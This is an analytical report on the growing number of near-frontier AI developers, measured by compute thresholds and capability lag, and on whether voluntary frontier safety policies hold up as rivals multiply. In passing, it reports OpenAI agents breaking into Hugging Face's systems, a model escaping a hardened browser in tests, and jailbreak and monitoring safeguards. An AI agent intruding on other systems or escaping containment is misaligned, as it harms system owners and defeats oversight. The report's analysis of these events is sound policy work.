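# The Growing Number of Near-Frontier AI Developers and the Durability of Voluntary Safety Commitments

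## What counts as a near-frontier developer and as a voluntary safety commitment?

A frontier AI model is among the most capable general-purpose models of its time, or among those trained with the most computing power. In 2020 only a handful of organizations could train a model close to that level. The group now includes start-ups, Chinese companies and developers that let anyone download their models. Many in the group have promised to test their models for severe dangers and to hold back any they cannot make safe. The law did not require most of these promises. People disagree about whether such promises can last as competitors multiply, partly because they count competitors differently and partly because "keeping a promise" can mean several things.

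### Three ways to measure closeness to the frontier

A language model consists of a long list of numbers, called parameters or weights. During training, the developer's chips repeatedly adjust these numbers until the model predicts its training data well. Training compute is the total amount of arithmetic this takes, measured in floating point operations (FLOP), each of which is roughly one addition or multiplication. People write the totals as powers of ten. For example, 10²⁵ FLOP is a one followed by 25 zeros, and 10²⁶ FLOP is ten times as much, or one "order of magnitude" more.

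Developers often don't disclose how much compute they used to train a model. In those cases, Epoch AI, a research group with a public database of more than 3,600 models, estimates the amount from the model's design and training data, or from the hardware and how long it ran. The group treats its "confident" estimates as accurate within a factor of 3, its "likely" ones within a factor of 10 and its "speculative" ones within a factor of 30.

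The simplest way to define a near-frontier developer is by a fixed compute threshold. The EU's AI Act puts extra duties on providers of general-purpose models above 10²⁵ FLOP, and the Biden administration's AI Diffusion Framework set its threshold at 10²⁶. Developers can tell in advance whether they will cross a fixed threshold. But the compute used to train leading models has been growing four- to fivefold a year. At that pace, a model that matches today's largest will have only a tenth of the leading models' compute in about a year and a half, yet it will still be above the threshold. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (Kumar and Manning, 2025) forecasts that between 103 and 306 models will have passed 10²⁵ FLOP by the end of 2028.

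Kumar and Manning also tried a moving threshold that counts only models within a factor of ten of the largest training run so far. Under this threshold, their median forecast stays at 14 to 16 new models a year through 2028. Epoch AI's threshold also moves, but it is based on rank. It calls a model a "frontier model" if it is in the top five by training compute when it comes out. This definition is poorly suited to measuring whether the group has grown, because the list has five places no matter how many organizations are close behind.

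Compute measures only what went into a model, and some developers achieve more with less of it. Capability lag is a measure of results. *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026) defines it as the time between a model's release and the earliest date on which any proprietary model scored at least as high on the same test. GLM-5.2, from the Chinese developer Z.ai, scored 51 on one index of hard tests, a level that OpenAI's GPT-5.4 had reached 3.4 months earlier. The leading model by then, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, scored 60, so a model can have a short lag at its own level of performance and still be far behind the best model.

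The measured lag also depends on whether a test's questions are public. A comparison on 17 benchmarks, *How far behind are open models*, found downloadable models 8 to 10 months behind on tests with private questions and 4 to 6 months behind on tests with public ones.

The four models below show how much the yardsticks can differ. The figures come from Epoch AI, whose capability index combines many tests into one score. The count is as of the end of January 2026, and for simplicity the lag is measured only among these four models.

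| Model (developer) | Release | Training compute (FLOP) | Score | Above 10²⁵ FLOP? | Within a factor of ten of the largest? | Lag of six months or less? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4 (xAI) | July 2025 | 5.0 × 10²⁶ | 147 | Yes | Yes | Yes (none) |
| GPT-5 (OpenAI) | August 2025 | 6.6 × 10²⁵ | 150 | Yes | Yes | Yes (none) |
| Qwen3-Max (Alibaba) | September 2025 | 1.5 × 10²⁵ | 145 | Yes | No | Yes (2.5 months) |
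| Kimi K2.5 (Moonshot) | January 2026 | 5.8 × 10²⁴ | 148 | No | No | Yes (5.7 months) |
| **Developers counted** | | | | **3** | **2** | **4** |

Moonshot, a Chinese company, fails both compute tests even though its model outscores Grok 4, for which xAI used perhaps 86 times as much compute. Conversely, a developer that had stopped work in March 2023 with something like GPT-4 (2.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP and a score of 126) would still clear the fixed line almost three years later.

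These counts are less certain than they look in the table. Epoch AI labels the compute estimates for Grok 4, GPT-5 and Qwen3-Max speculative, and the true figure for Qwen3-Max could be anywhere between 5 × 10²³ and 4.5 × 10²⁶ FLOP. The scores also have error ranges, and those for GPT-5 and Kimi K2.5 mostly overlap. Compute is still the better guide to who can afford a very large training run. Capability lag is probably the best measure for judging whether rivals put pressure on a developer's promises, because customers and attackers care about what a model can do rather than what it cost to train.

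### What a frontier safety policy contains

Voluntary safety commitments come in two main forms. Some are joint pledges to governments, like those companies made at the White House in 2023 and in Seoul in 2024. Others are frontier safety policies, which each developer writes and publishes for itself. These policies contain most of the detail.

METR, the organization that introduced the idea of frontier AI safety policies in 2023, compares the published examples in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025). Most policies cover the threats of help with biological weapons, cyberattacks, and the automation of AI research. For each threat, a developer typically sets a capability threshold, a level of dangerous ability at which ordinary precautions no longer suffice. The developer then describes how and when it will test for that ability, how it will protect the weights from theft,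 and what it will do to stop misuse. It also specifies when it would halt release or development, who oversees these measures, and how it may change the policy.

The if-then commitment connects these parts. Carnegie Endowment's *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (2024) gives the general form: if a model has capability X, protections Y must be in place, and the developer will delay its work if they are not ready. Part of the appeal is political, because someone who expects dangerous models next year and someone who never expects them can accept the same promise. The second person thinks it will require little more than some testing.

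OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets two thresholds for cyberattacks, High and Critical. A model is at the Critical level if it can, without human help, find and exploit previously unknown flaws in many well-protected systems, or if it can plan and carry out a new kind of attack on a hardened target given only a general goal. OpenAI runs automated tests and sets their warning levels in advance. It is supposed to test a version of the model that hardly ever refuses and has the best available tools, because an attacker would look for such a version.

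The results go to the Safety Advisory Group, a committee of OpenAI leaders. The group can conclude that the model has or has not crossed a threshold, or ask for deeper study, for instance by outside experts. At the High level, OpenAI must have sufficient safeguards before release. At the Critical level, it also needs them during development, and must "halt further development" until it has specified them. The group assesses the safeguards and makes a recommendation, OpenAI's leadership decides, and a board committee oversees the decision.

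In August 2026 OpenAI applied this procedure to an unreleased model called Astra. After a few days of striking test results, it announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out the Critical level. It paused activities involving Astra that did not yet meet stricter security controls. Eleven days later, in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), it described a two-week pause in one type of training for its latest models and said that its largest planned run remained on hold. OpenAI was reacting both to Astra and to a separate incident in which its agents had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing models.

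On 1 September, OpenAI formally found in *Path to Astra* (2026) that Astra had crossed the Critical threshold. In tests led by experts, the model had broken out of a hardened browser and taken full control of an operating system. By then OpenAI had trained it to refuse more harmful requests and had added monitors that can stop a task midway. In tests with jailbreaks, which are tricks for getting round a model's restrictions, Astra refused 91.5% of harmful requests, against 59% for its predecessor. The company judged these safeguards sufficient for release. It limited the most advanced cyber functions to a small group of testers, as Axios reported in *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026).

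The sequence was a test result, a suspected threshold, a partial pause, a confirmed threshold, new safeguards and a restricted release. At each step, OpenAI was interpreting a framework it had written itself. For example, whether a partial pause amounts to a halt depends on when one thinks the company had "specified" its safeguards. The framework also contains a competitor clause, which allows OpenAI to lower its own requirements under certain conditions if another developer releases a comparably dangerous model without comparable protection.

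### Open weights and hosted models

Most of the Astra safeguards work only because the model runs on computers that OpenAI controls. People use such a model through the company's app or through an API, which lets other software send requests and receive answers. Because the developer never releases the weights, it can watch for abuse, close an account, add a filter overnight or withdraw the model.

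The developer of an open-weight model, such as Kimi K2.5, publishes the weights, so anyone can download, run and modify them. The developer can still offer a hosted service, but so can others. For example, Epoch AI ran some of its tests of Kimi K2.5 through Fireworks, a separate company. Some developers attach a licence that restricts use, which may matter in court but doesn't technically prevent anyone from running the model.

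Among the good reasons to publish weights, Semafor's *Open-weight AI models are catching up to the frontier, analysis finds* (2026) mentions easier collaboration and the freedom to adapt a model to one's own needs. But that freedom includes removing the safeguards. A model learns to refuse dangerous requests through training that changes its weights, so someone with the weights can train the refusals away, as the Carnegie Endowment primer points out. The same is true of stolen weights, which is why frontier safety policies focus so much on theft.

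Publishing a model's weights is also irreversible in practice. A developer that discovers a dangerous ability after release can take down a hosted model, but it cannot recall copies from other people's machines. Under OpenAI's framework, which makes some allowance for this, releasing weights is a change that can call for a new assessment, and testers of such a model should retrain it as an attacker might.

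### Coverage, compliance, durability and enforceability

A claim that voluntary commitments are working, or that they have failed, can refer to quite different things.

Coverage is the share of near-frontier developers that have made a given commitment, so any problem with the yardstick used to define "near-frontier" also affects coverage. If only xAI and OpenAI, of the four developers in the table, had signed a pledge, its coverage would be 100% by distance from the largest training run, 67% by the fixed threshold and 50% by capability lag.

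Compliance is whether a developer did what its commitment said while that commitment was in force. Durability is whether the commitment keeps its content over time. A developer can comply fully with a commitment that does not last. Suppose a developer promises in January to have an outside laboratory test every model before release, edits the policy in June to make the test optional, and in July releases a model that nobody outside has tested. The developer has complied fully, because the July release breaks no rule in force at the time. Coverage, if measured by counting published policies, has not changed either. A reader would have to compare the January and June texts to notice that the developer had dropped its promise.

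Milder versions of this happen in practice. OpenAI's original framework listed persuasion, a model's power to change people's beliefs, as a risk to test for. The April 2025 version dropped it. OpenAI said the framework should deal only with harms on the scale of thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, and left persuasion to its other rules. That may well be a sensible division, and the same revision gave AI self-improvement its own category. But since then, OpenAI has been able to skip a persuasion test without breaching the framework.

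Anthropic's pause commitment is a more significant example. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) describes itself as "a public commitment not to train or deploy" potentially catastrophic models without adequate safeguards. According to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, the company released a substantially changed version in February 2026. By July the company was on version 3.4 of the *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026). Anyone judging compliance therefore has to specify which version they mean.

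A commitment is enforceable if someone can penalize the developer for breaking it. In the imaginary case, this depends on whether any customer, investor, court or regulator could penalize the developer for the June edit. A voluntary commitment can also later become legally binding. California's Senate Bill 53 requires large frontier developers to publish a safety framework and comply with it, although they still define their own thresholds.

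OpenAI now keeps its legal obligations and voluntary commitments in separate documents. Its *Frontier Governance Framework* addresses its legal duties, including those under the EU's AI Act, and depends on the compute thresholds in the law. The *Preparedness Framework* remains the company's own policy, which can go further than the law and applies regardless of a model's training compute.

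## How many organizations can train near-frontier models, and how has that changed since 2020?

When OpenAI trained GPT-3 in 2020, it became only the third organization to have used more than 10²³ FLOP on a single model, according to the dataset in *Tracking large-scale AI models* (Rahman, Owen and You, 2024). DeepMind was first, in 2017, with two programs that play the board game Go, and Google followed earlier in 2020 with a chatbot called Meena. DeepMind and Google already had the same parent company, so they could also be counted as one organization.

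By the end of March 2024, the same dataset included 81 models above 10²³ FLOP. American organizations had developed 43 of them and Chinese organizations 19, and anyone could download the weights of 38. This was not growth in the number of near-frontier developers, because by then a 10²³ FLOP training run cost hundreds of thousands of dollars, which a university could afford, and GPT-4 had used about 200 times as much compute.

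### Thirteen developers above 10²⁵ FLOP

The EU AI Act's threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP of training compute separates developers better for the years since GPT-4. Epoch AI's list of models that probably reached it ends in mid-2025 and includes 33 models from twelve developers. Alibaba became the thirteenth in September 2025, if the speculative estimate of Qwen3-Max's training compute is right.

| Year | Developers with their first model above 10²⁵ FLOP (model, estimate in units of 10²⁵ FLOP) | Running total |
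|---|---|---|
| 2023 | OpenAI (GPT-4, 2.1), Inflection (Inflection-2, 1.0), Google (Gemini 1.0 Ultra, 5.0) | 3 |
| 2024 | Z.ai (GLM-4, 1.2), Mistral (Mistral Large, 1.1), Anthropic (Claude 3 Opus, 1.6), Aramco (Metabrain, 1.1), Nvidia (Nemotron-4 340B, 1.8), Meta (Llama 3.1-405B, 3.8), xAI (Grok-2, 3.0), ByteDance (Doubao-pro, 2.5) | 11 |
| 2025 | Huawei (Pangu Ultra, 1.1), Alibaba (Qwen3-Max, 1.5) | 13 |

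Eight of the thirteen developers arrived in 2024. They include a French start-up (Mistral), the world's main supplier of AI chips (Nvidia), the owner of TikTok (ByteDance) and a Saudi oil company (Aramco). Most of the 33 models on the list come from just three developers, though. OpenAI has eight, Google six and Anthropic five.

The count includes every developer that has ever crossed the threshold, so it cannot fall. Inflection, an American start-up, is still one of the thirteen, although it stopped competing in March 2024, when Microsoft hired most of its staff. Aramco and Huawei each have a single model on the list, barely above the threshold. DeepSeek and Moonshot are not on the list. DeepSeek, a Chinese company, became famous in January 2025 for a model that came close to OpenAI's best, but Epoch AI estimates that even its V3.2 model, from December 2025, was trained with only 4.2 × 10²⁴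 FLOP.

### Where the compute figures come from

The most reliable estimates of training compute come from direct calculation. Training takes roughly six floating-point operations (FLOP) per parameter for each token (a word or piece of a word) in the training data. Meta trained Llama 3.1-405B, which has 405 billion parameters, on about 15.6 trillion tokens, so training took about 6 × 405 billion × 15.6 trillion = 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP.

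If a developer keeps those numbers secret but the hardware is known, researchers can estimate training compute by multiplying the number of chips by their peak speed, the share of that speed they reach in practice, and the length of the run. For example, 10,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips running at 40% of their peak speed would perform about 3.4 × 10²⁵ operations in 100 days. Epoch AI estimated GPT-4's compute this way. For Mistral Large, it worked backwards from the cost of training and the price of renting chips.

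When a developer discloses none of this, Epoch AI infers the compute from test results. For each test, it fits an S-shaped curve of score against compute, using models whose compute is known. It then finds the compute that corresponds to the undisclosed model's score on each curve and takes the median across tests. Epoch AI checked the method on models with known compute, leaving each one out of the curve-fitting in turn. The estimates were off by a factor of 2.2 on average, with a 90% range from 1.1 to 5.

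An error of that size can change the count. Alibaba's Qwen2.5-72B took 7.9 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train, but the method gave 1.5 × 10²⁵, which would have put Alibaba over the threshold a year early. Still, seven of the twelve developers on the list have at least one model whose estimate is more than 2.2 times the threshold. The other five are Aramco, Huawei, Inflection, Mistral and Nvidia, and Inflection published its own figure.

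The method doesn't work for reasoning models such as OpenAI's o1, which do much of their computing while they answer. Eight models on the list have no figure. Epoch AI included them because their performance and their developers' large supply of chips made a smaller training run seem unlikely. All eight come from OpenAI or Google, so they add to the number of models but not the number of developers. Epoch AI also names 22 models that it believes are below the threshold but cannot rule out, and some of those could add a developer.

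### A threshold that stands still

When GPT-4 came out in 2023, 10²⁵ FLOP was about half the compute used to train the largest known model. When xAI released Grok 4 in July 2025, it was one fiftieth. Training a model with more than 10²⁵ FLOP was therefore much less exceptional in 2025 than when OpenAI did it in 2023.

Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* estimates that OpenAI had computing capacity equivalent to 103,000 H100 chips in 2023 and 1.7 million in 2025. A company with the equivalent of one million could carry out dozens of training runs the size of GPT-4's at the same time.

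A threshold that moves with the largest run gives a very different count. At the end of 2024, the largest run on Epoch AI's list was Gemini 1.0 Ultra's, at 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP. All eleven developers then on the list were within a factor of ten of it, and so was Alibaba. Then xAI trained Grok-3 with an estimated 4.6 × 10²⁶ FLOP. By mid-2025, only five developers had a model within a factor of ten of that: xAI, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta, whose model was still in training. In half a year, the fixed count had risen by one, while the moving count had fallen by more than half. The moving count fell because xAI's run was so much larger, not because the other developers had become less able.

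Kumar and Manning provide a longer series, although they count models rather than developers. They count 2 models above 10²³ FLOP in 2020, 9 in 2021, 29 in 2022 and 54 in 2023, a 27-fold increase in three years. The number of models within a factor of ten of the largest training run was 7, 19, 16 and 11 in the same years, rising in 2021 and then falling.

Very few developers are known to have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ FLOP. xAI was the first, with Grok-3 in February 2025, according to Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025). Anthropic may be the second. Epoch AI lists Claude Opus 4 at 1.5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, but calls the estimate speculative and thinks the true figure could be as low as 5 × 10²⁵. Its later tables leave the entry blank.

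A large training run also doesn't guarantee a lead. According to Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, Grok 4 had more pretraining data than any earlier model, but testers did not find it markedly better than GPT-5 or Claude Opus 4. Some observers suspect that xAI lacked its rivals' improvements in training methods.

### Counting by capability

The score in the previous section's table is the Epoch Capabilities Index, which Epoch AI builds from 41 benchmarks. No model has been tested on all of them, so Epoch AI estimates each benchmark's difficulty from the models tested on several, and a model earns more points for doing well on harder ones. Epoch AI sets the scale so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet, from June 2024, scores 130 and GPT-5 scores 150. Among non-reasoning models, the best score rose by about 6 points a year. Epoch AI estimates that the best score has risen by 14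 points a year since the first reasoning models appeared in September 2024.

To count developers rather than models, one can take each developer's best score and see how many are within eight points of the leader. Eight points was the average gap between the best open-weight and closed models in early 2026. The results are:

- two developers at the end of 2023 (OpenAI and Anthropic)
- two at the end of 2024 (OpenAI and Google)
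- three at the end of 2025 (OpenAI, Google and Anthropic)
- eight on 13 August 2026, after xAI, Meta, Moonshot, Alibaba and DeepSeek had joined those three.

The apparent jump in the number of developers near the top depends heavily on the cutoff. Mistral missed it by less than 0.2 points in 2023, Anthropic by 0.4 in 2024 and xAI by less than 0.2 in 2025. With a cutoff of ten points, the four counts would be 6, 4, 6 and 8. The scores aren't precise enough to separate developers by less than half a point. Epoch AI gives most recent models an error range of several points, and it revises scores as new results come in. For example, Meta's Muse Spark went from 155.1 in one table to 152.6 in a later one.

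Eight points also represented a longer lag in 2023. At that year's pace, the leaders needed about sixteen months to gain eight points, and they now need about seven. Measuring capability lag in months avoids this problem. If a developer counts as near-frontier when its best model scores at least as high as the world's best model did twelve months earlier, there were two near-frontier developers at the end of 2023, nine at the end of 2024, eight at the end of 2025 and ten in August 2026. With a six-month limit, the counts for the same dates are one, six, three and five.

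By this measure, most of the growth happened during 2024, and there has been little since. It is probably the fairest of the capability counts because it doesn't depend on how fast the leaders are moving. It is weaker for 2023 because the index has no score for Gemini 1.0 Ultra, which Google had already announced.

The group's membership has changed more than its size. OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, xAI, DeepSeek and Alibaba were within twelve months of the frontier at each of the last three dates. Microsoft and Mistral were in the group at the end of 2024 but have since fallen out of it. Mistral's best model in August 2026 was 20 points behind the leader. Moonshot and Z.ai joined during 2025, so four of the eight developers were then Chinese. The American start-up Thinking Machines joined in July 2026 with its first model in the index.

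Meta dropped out of the near-frontier group and later returned. At the end of 2025 its best model, Llama 4 Maverick, had 133 points, a level Anthropic had passed fourteen months earlier. In April 2026 Meta released Muse Spark and was near the frontier again. So a developer that falls behind may be able to return, at least if it has Meta's resources.

Data are sparser for earlier years, and Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* has scores for only a few models from 2021 and 2022. At the end of 2022, OpenAI led with GPT-3.5, and Google, DeepMind, and a partnership of Microsoft and Nvidia had models within twelve months of the frontier. All four developers were large companies or backed by one. No Chinese developer had a model that close to the frontier, and neither did any developer that published its models' weights.

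### How far behind are Chinese and open-weight models?

Every model that has led the index since 2023 came from the United States. Epoch AI found that the best Chinese models trailed by seven months on average, with a range of four to fourteen months. Those figures run to the end of 2025.

The newest general estimate of the lag is shorter for open-weight models. Epoch AI reported in May 2026 that the best open-weight models had trailed the best closed models by an average of four months since January, up slightly from the three months it found in October 2025. The Chinese and open-weight averages cover different periods, so they don't show that open-weight models are ahead of Chinese ones. The two groups largely overlap, since Chinese companies now make most of the leading open-weight models.

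The lag is four months, but the average gap of eight points is equivalent to nearly seven months of progress at the current pace. The two figures probably differ because the leading score rises in jumps. If it goes from 150 to 158 in one day, a model that reaches 151 a month later has a lag of one month, although it is seven points behind the leader.

Kimi K3, an open-weight model that Moonshot released on 16 July 2026, illustrates both the method and its uncertainty. It scored 157.3 in Epoch AI's data. OpenAI's GPT-5.4 Pro had passed that level on 5 March, so Kimi K3 was a little over four months behind. But the 90% range for Kimi K3's score runs from 154.7, which would mean a lag of about seven months, to 159.7, which would mean less than three.

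A lag estimated from a single model is rough, because a small difference in score can change it by months. DeepSeek's updated V4 Pro, from 13 August, scored 155.2, just above the 155.1 of OpenAI's GPT-5.2 Pro, which puts DeepSeek six months behind. A score 0.2 points lower would have put it eight months behind. An average over several models is better.

The lag is longer on cyber capabilities. Epoch AI's *Leading AI companies* page reports that in October 2026 the best open-weight model, Z.ai's GLM-5.3, was six to seven months behind closed models in this area. Together with the longer lags on private test questions described in the previous section, this suggests that four months is a low estimate for at least some of the abilities that safety policies cover.

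Other measures make the gap look smaller. *US and China Reach Near Parity in AI Model Performance, Report Finds* (Caixin Global, 2026) says Stanford's AI Index put the best American and Chinese models only 2.7% apart. But a 2.7% gap in test scores could mean a lag of a few weeks or most of a year, depending on how fast scores on that test are rising. Developers' own comparisons can also favor their models. *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* (scaling01, 2026) reports that, on the 35 benchmarks Moonshot chose to publish, Kimi K3 beat GPT-5.6 Sol on 19 and Claude Fable 5 on 12. Kimi K3 came third behind those two in an outside index by the testing company Artificial Analysis.

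### Models that nobody outside can count

All of these counts depend on what developers announce. Rahman, Owen and You say they do not know how many large models companies have kept secret, and they did not try to work out which organizations could build one. The counts therefore leave out any organization that could train a near-frontier model but is not known to have done so.

Secrecy affects the two kinds of count in opposite ways. It makes a count based on a fixed compute threshold too low, because some training runs above the threshold never become known. Epoch AI's tables have no compute figure for most models released in 2026. Moonshot's Kimi K3 may have been missed this way. It has 2.8 trillion parameters, nearly three times as many as Kimi K2.5, which took an estimated 5.8 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train. If compute grew in proportion, Moonshot has crossed 10²⁵ FLOP and should be counted as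 the fourteenth developer above that threshold. But this is only a guess, because compute depends on how many parameters are active at once and on the amount of training data.

Secrecy probably makes the capability counts too high, because the leaders have the most to hold back. On 13 August 2026, Claude Fable 5 still had the best score in the index, set on 9 June. But OpenAI already had Astra, the unreleased model whose cyber abilities led the company to pause some of its work that month. If the index had included Astra, fewer than eight developers might have been within eight points of the leader.

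The August count is also dated. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra in November, and Google has released its Gemini 4 models (Artificial Analysis, 2026). Epoch AI's trend line reaches 168 points by mid-November. If the leading model scored 168, only Anthropic's and OpenAI's August models would be within eight points of it. The other developers have also had time to improve, but it would be a mistake to assume that eight developers are still that close.

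Secrecy was less of a problem in 2022. Google, DeepMind, and Microsoft and Nvidia had not released their models, but they had described them in papers, so outsiders could estimate the models' compute and compare their results. Today, the public may not know that an unreleased model exists until its developer mentions it.

### Forecasts and what happened

In April 2025, Kumar and Manning forecast that there would be 32 to 64 models above 10²⁵ FLOP by the end of 2025 and 103 to 306 by the end of 2028, with a median of 165 for 2028. They expected the total compute used for AI worldwide to grow about fourfold a year and assigned 30% to 40% of it to training models for release. They then divided that share among models of different sizes in the same proportions as in past years, with about 90% going to models within a factor of ten of the largest.

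The early results fit the model. It gives 23 for the end of 2024, when Epoch AI had found 24. By mid-2025 the list had reached 33, which was already within the model's range for the end of that year. Every observed number from 2020 to 2023 also falls within the model's ranges, but this is weaker support than it sounds because the model was built using data from those years.

The forecasts for 10²⁶ FLOP fit the record less well. Kumar and Manning expected 3 to 11 models above that level by the end of 2025. Epoch AI used spending on the largest training run and the historical spread of model sizes to project 10 by the start of 2026 and about 30 by the start of 2027. Its projection for 2027 was 10 in a less bullish scenario and 80 in a more bullish one. Two or three such models are known: Grok-3, Grok 4 and perhaps Claude Opus 4.

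One explanation is that the biggest runs stopped growing for a while. Leading companies have put much of their compute into experiments that make training more efficient, and the estimate for GPT-5, 6.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP, is barely higher than the estimate for GPT-4.5 half a year earlier. The other is that the large runs took place but outsiders cannot measure them. In September 2026, Epoch AI still listed Grok 4 as the largest known run, but it also estimated that frontier training compute grows about fivefold a year. If that growth had continued from Grok 4, the largest run would by then have been above 3 × 10²⁷ FLOP. Both explanations are plausible, and the low known total is not good evidence that the forecasts were wrong.

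Both forecasts count models rather than developers, and one company can train many of those models, as OpenAI has. Kumar and Manning expect more developers to reach the largest scale, but this is an assumption of their forecasting model, not a result. Their evidence for it is mixed. They look at the share of each year's total training compute that went into the largest model, because a model that used half the total would leave room for at most one other of the same size. That share was 46% in 2020 (GPT-3), 15% in 2022, about 37% in 2023 (Gemini Ultra) and roughly 10% in 2024.

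Epoch AI's median scenario has 11 models in 2030 with more than a tenth of the largest run's compute, compared with 3 in the conservative scenario and 56 in the aggressive one. Epoch also projects over 200 models above 10²⁶ FLOP by 2030, about twenty times as many as it expects to be near the frontier that year.

### The counts side by side

The table gives the number of developers at the end of each year, except for the last column, which gives the number on 13 August 2026. The compute rows include only publicly known runs. A dash means there is too little data for a count.

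| Yardstick | 2020 | 2021 | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 | Aug. 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Has ever trained a model above 10²⁵ FLOP | 0 | 0 | 0 | 3 | 11 | 13 | 13 or more |
| Has ever trained a model above 10²⁶ FLOP | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 or 2 | 1 or more |
| Within a factor of ten of the largest known run | – | – | – | 3 or more | 12 or more | 5 (mid-year) | – |
| Within 8 index points of the leader | – | – | 3 | 2 | 2 | 3 | 8 |
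| At most 6 months behind the frontier | – | – | 1 | 1 | 6 | 3 | 5 |
| At most 12 months behind the frontier | – | – | 4 | 2 | 9 | 8 | 10 |

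## How do new developers catch up, and what still keeps others out?

DeepSeek trained its reasoning model R1 with about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP. OpenAI's o1, which R1 nearly matched, may have taken ten times as much, according to a speculative estimate in Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026). Latecomers usually have far less compute than the leaders and make up for it in several ways at once.

### Money and rented chips

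A new developer doesn't have to build a data center. Epoch AI reports that OpenAI and Anthropic own very little of the hardware they use. They rent the rest from companies such as Microsoft, Amazon, Google and Oracle. Anthropic also rents from SpaceX, which now includes the rival developer xAI. Epoch AI estimates that Anthropic spent $433 million on compute and infrastructure in 2023 and nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026 alone.

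A follower can spend much less than a leading developer. The Chinese companies MiniMax and Z.ai had to disclose their spending when they listed their shares in Hong Kong in January 2026. *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) found that MiniMax spent $141 million on compute for research and development over a year and Z.ai spent $216 million. OpenAI spent about $5 billion in 2024.

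Most of that money paid for experiments, synthetic data and models that were never released. The final training runs of released models took about 10% of the total at OpenAI, 12% at Z.ai and 23% at MiniMax, so the full cost of developing a model can be four to ten times the cost of its final run. A follower should be able to skip some experiments, because the leaders have already shown what works. That would make the final run a larger share of its spending, which fits MiniMax's figure but not Z.ai's, and three companies are too few to settle the question.

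A newcomer that rents chips must still pay for the next, larger training run. China's six leading AI companies together earn only about a tenth as much from AI as OpenAI and Anthropic do.

### Researchers who leave to start a rival

Former OpenAI employees founded Anthropic in 2021. Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's former chief scientist, co-founded Safe Superintelligence in 2024, and Mira Murati, its former chief technology officer, launched Thinking Machines in 2025. Founders like these know which ideas worked at scale and, perhaps more usefully, which ones failed. Their reputations also attract investors before they have a product. Thinking Machines took only about a year and a half to get within twelve months of the frontier.

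Safe Superintelligence is harder to place because it said at its founding that its first product would be a safe superintelligence. A company with that plan could do well for years without appearing in any count of released models.

The knowledge that departing researchers take with them goes out of date, and the researchers can be hired back. Meta recruited Safe Superintelligence's chief executive, Daniel Gross, in 2025. Leading developers also pay more. According to Epoch AI, early-career researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic earn about twice as much as those at DeepSeek, even after adjusting for purchasing power.

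### Waiting for a capability to get cheaper

Better algorithms and training data let a developer reach the same capability with less compute each year. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* gives a best guess of a tenfold reduction per year, with an 80% chance that the true figure is between twofold and fiftyfold.

Grok 4's training run is the largest with a published cost estimate. Epoch AI estimates that xAI used 246 million hours of computing on Nvidia's H100 chips. At about $2 an hour, that comes to $490 million. Suppose a newcomer wants an equally capable model and pays the same price for chips.

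| Efficiency gain per year | Cost of matching Grok 4 one year later | Two years later |
|---|---|---|
| 2× | $245 million | $123 million |
| 10× (best guess) | $49 million | $4.9 million |
| 50× | $9.8 million | $0.2 million |

These figures cover only the final run. If the newcomer's $49 million final run took the same share of its research compute spending as MiniMax's or Z.ai's did, the newcomer would spend roughly $220 million to $400 million on research compute in total, at least as much as Z.ai spent on it in a year.

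Waiting a year makes a frontier model affordable for a newcomer to match, but by then that model is a year old. If the largest training run grew fivefold during that year, in line with the long-run trend, it would cost about $2.5 billion at the same price per operation.

Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 provides a rough check on the table. It scored slightly higher than Grok 4 only half a year later, and its final training run would have cost about $6 million at Grok 4's price per operation. That is a faster drop in cost than even the 50× row implies. But Grok 4 was probably inefficient for its size, which made its score easier to beat, and Moonshot may have benefited from using other companies' models.

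*The Closing Window* (2026) notes that published estimates of the rate of algorithmic progress range from threefold to sixtyfold a year. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, put the fall in cost at roughly fourfold a year in an interview with ChinaTalk in early 2025. The sixtyfold figure comes from *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, by MIRI, a research institute that favors strict limits on AI. That estimate uses only models that reached a given score with less compute than any earlier model. This is closer to a newcomer's situation than an average over all developers, but the result depends on subjective weights for different capability levels.

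The gain may also be smaller for developers with little compute. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) took a small language model, undid known improvements one at a time and measured how much more compute it needed. Most of the improvements had each reduced compute by less than a factor of two. Together, the improvements reduced it by a factor of 7.9, less than the 21.7 that multiplying the separate reductions would give. Earlier work had estimated the total gain from 2012 to 2023 at a factor of 22,000.

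Gundlach and colleagues attribute most of the difference to the switch from an older design, the LSTM, to the Transformer, which nearly all language models now use. In their experiments, the Transformer's advantage grew with scale, from about sixfold at 10¹⁵ FLOP to 26-fold at 3 × 10¹⁶. If the pattern holds, a university benefits much less from the same idea than a large company does. This dependence on scale is less of an obstacle for a company that can afford 10²⁵ FLOP. The experiments stopped at 10¹⁸ FLOP, so applying their results to today's models requires a very long extrapolation.

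### Published methods and open weights

Newcomers can also copy existing systems, which helps partly because they already know the result is possible. After OpenAI released o1, several developers built reasoning models within months, some with several times less compute. A small academic team came close to reproducing AlphaFold 2, DeepMind's program for predicting protein structures, within seven months of its release.

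SemiAnalysis' *Are open models catching up?* describes a cycle. A leading developer pulls ahead with an advance, the others work out how it was done, and the gap closes until the next advance. This has happened with the scaling of early models, then with reasoning, and then with agents.

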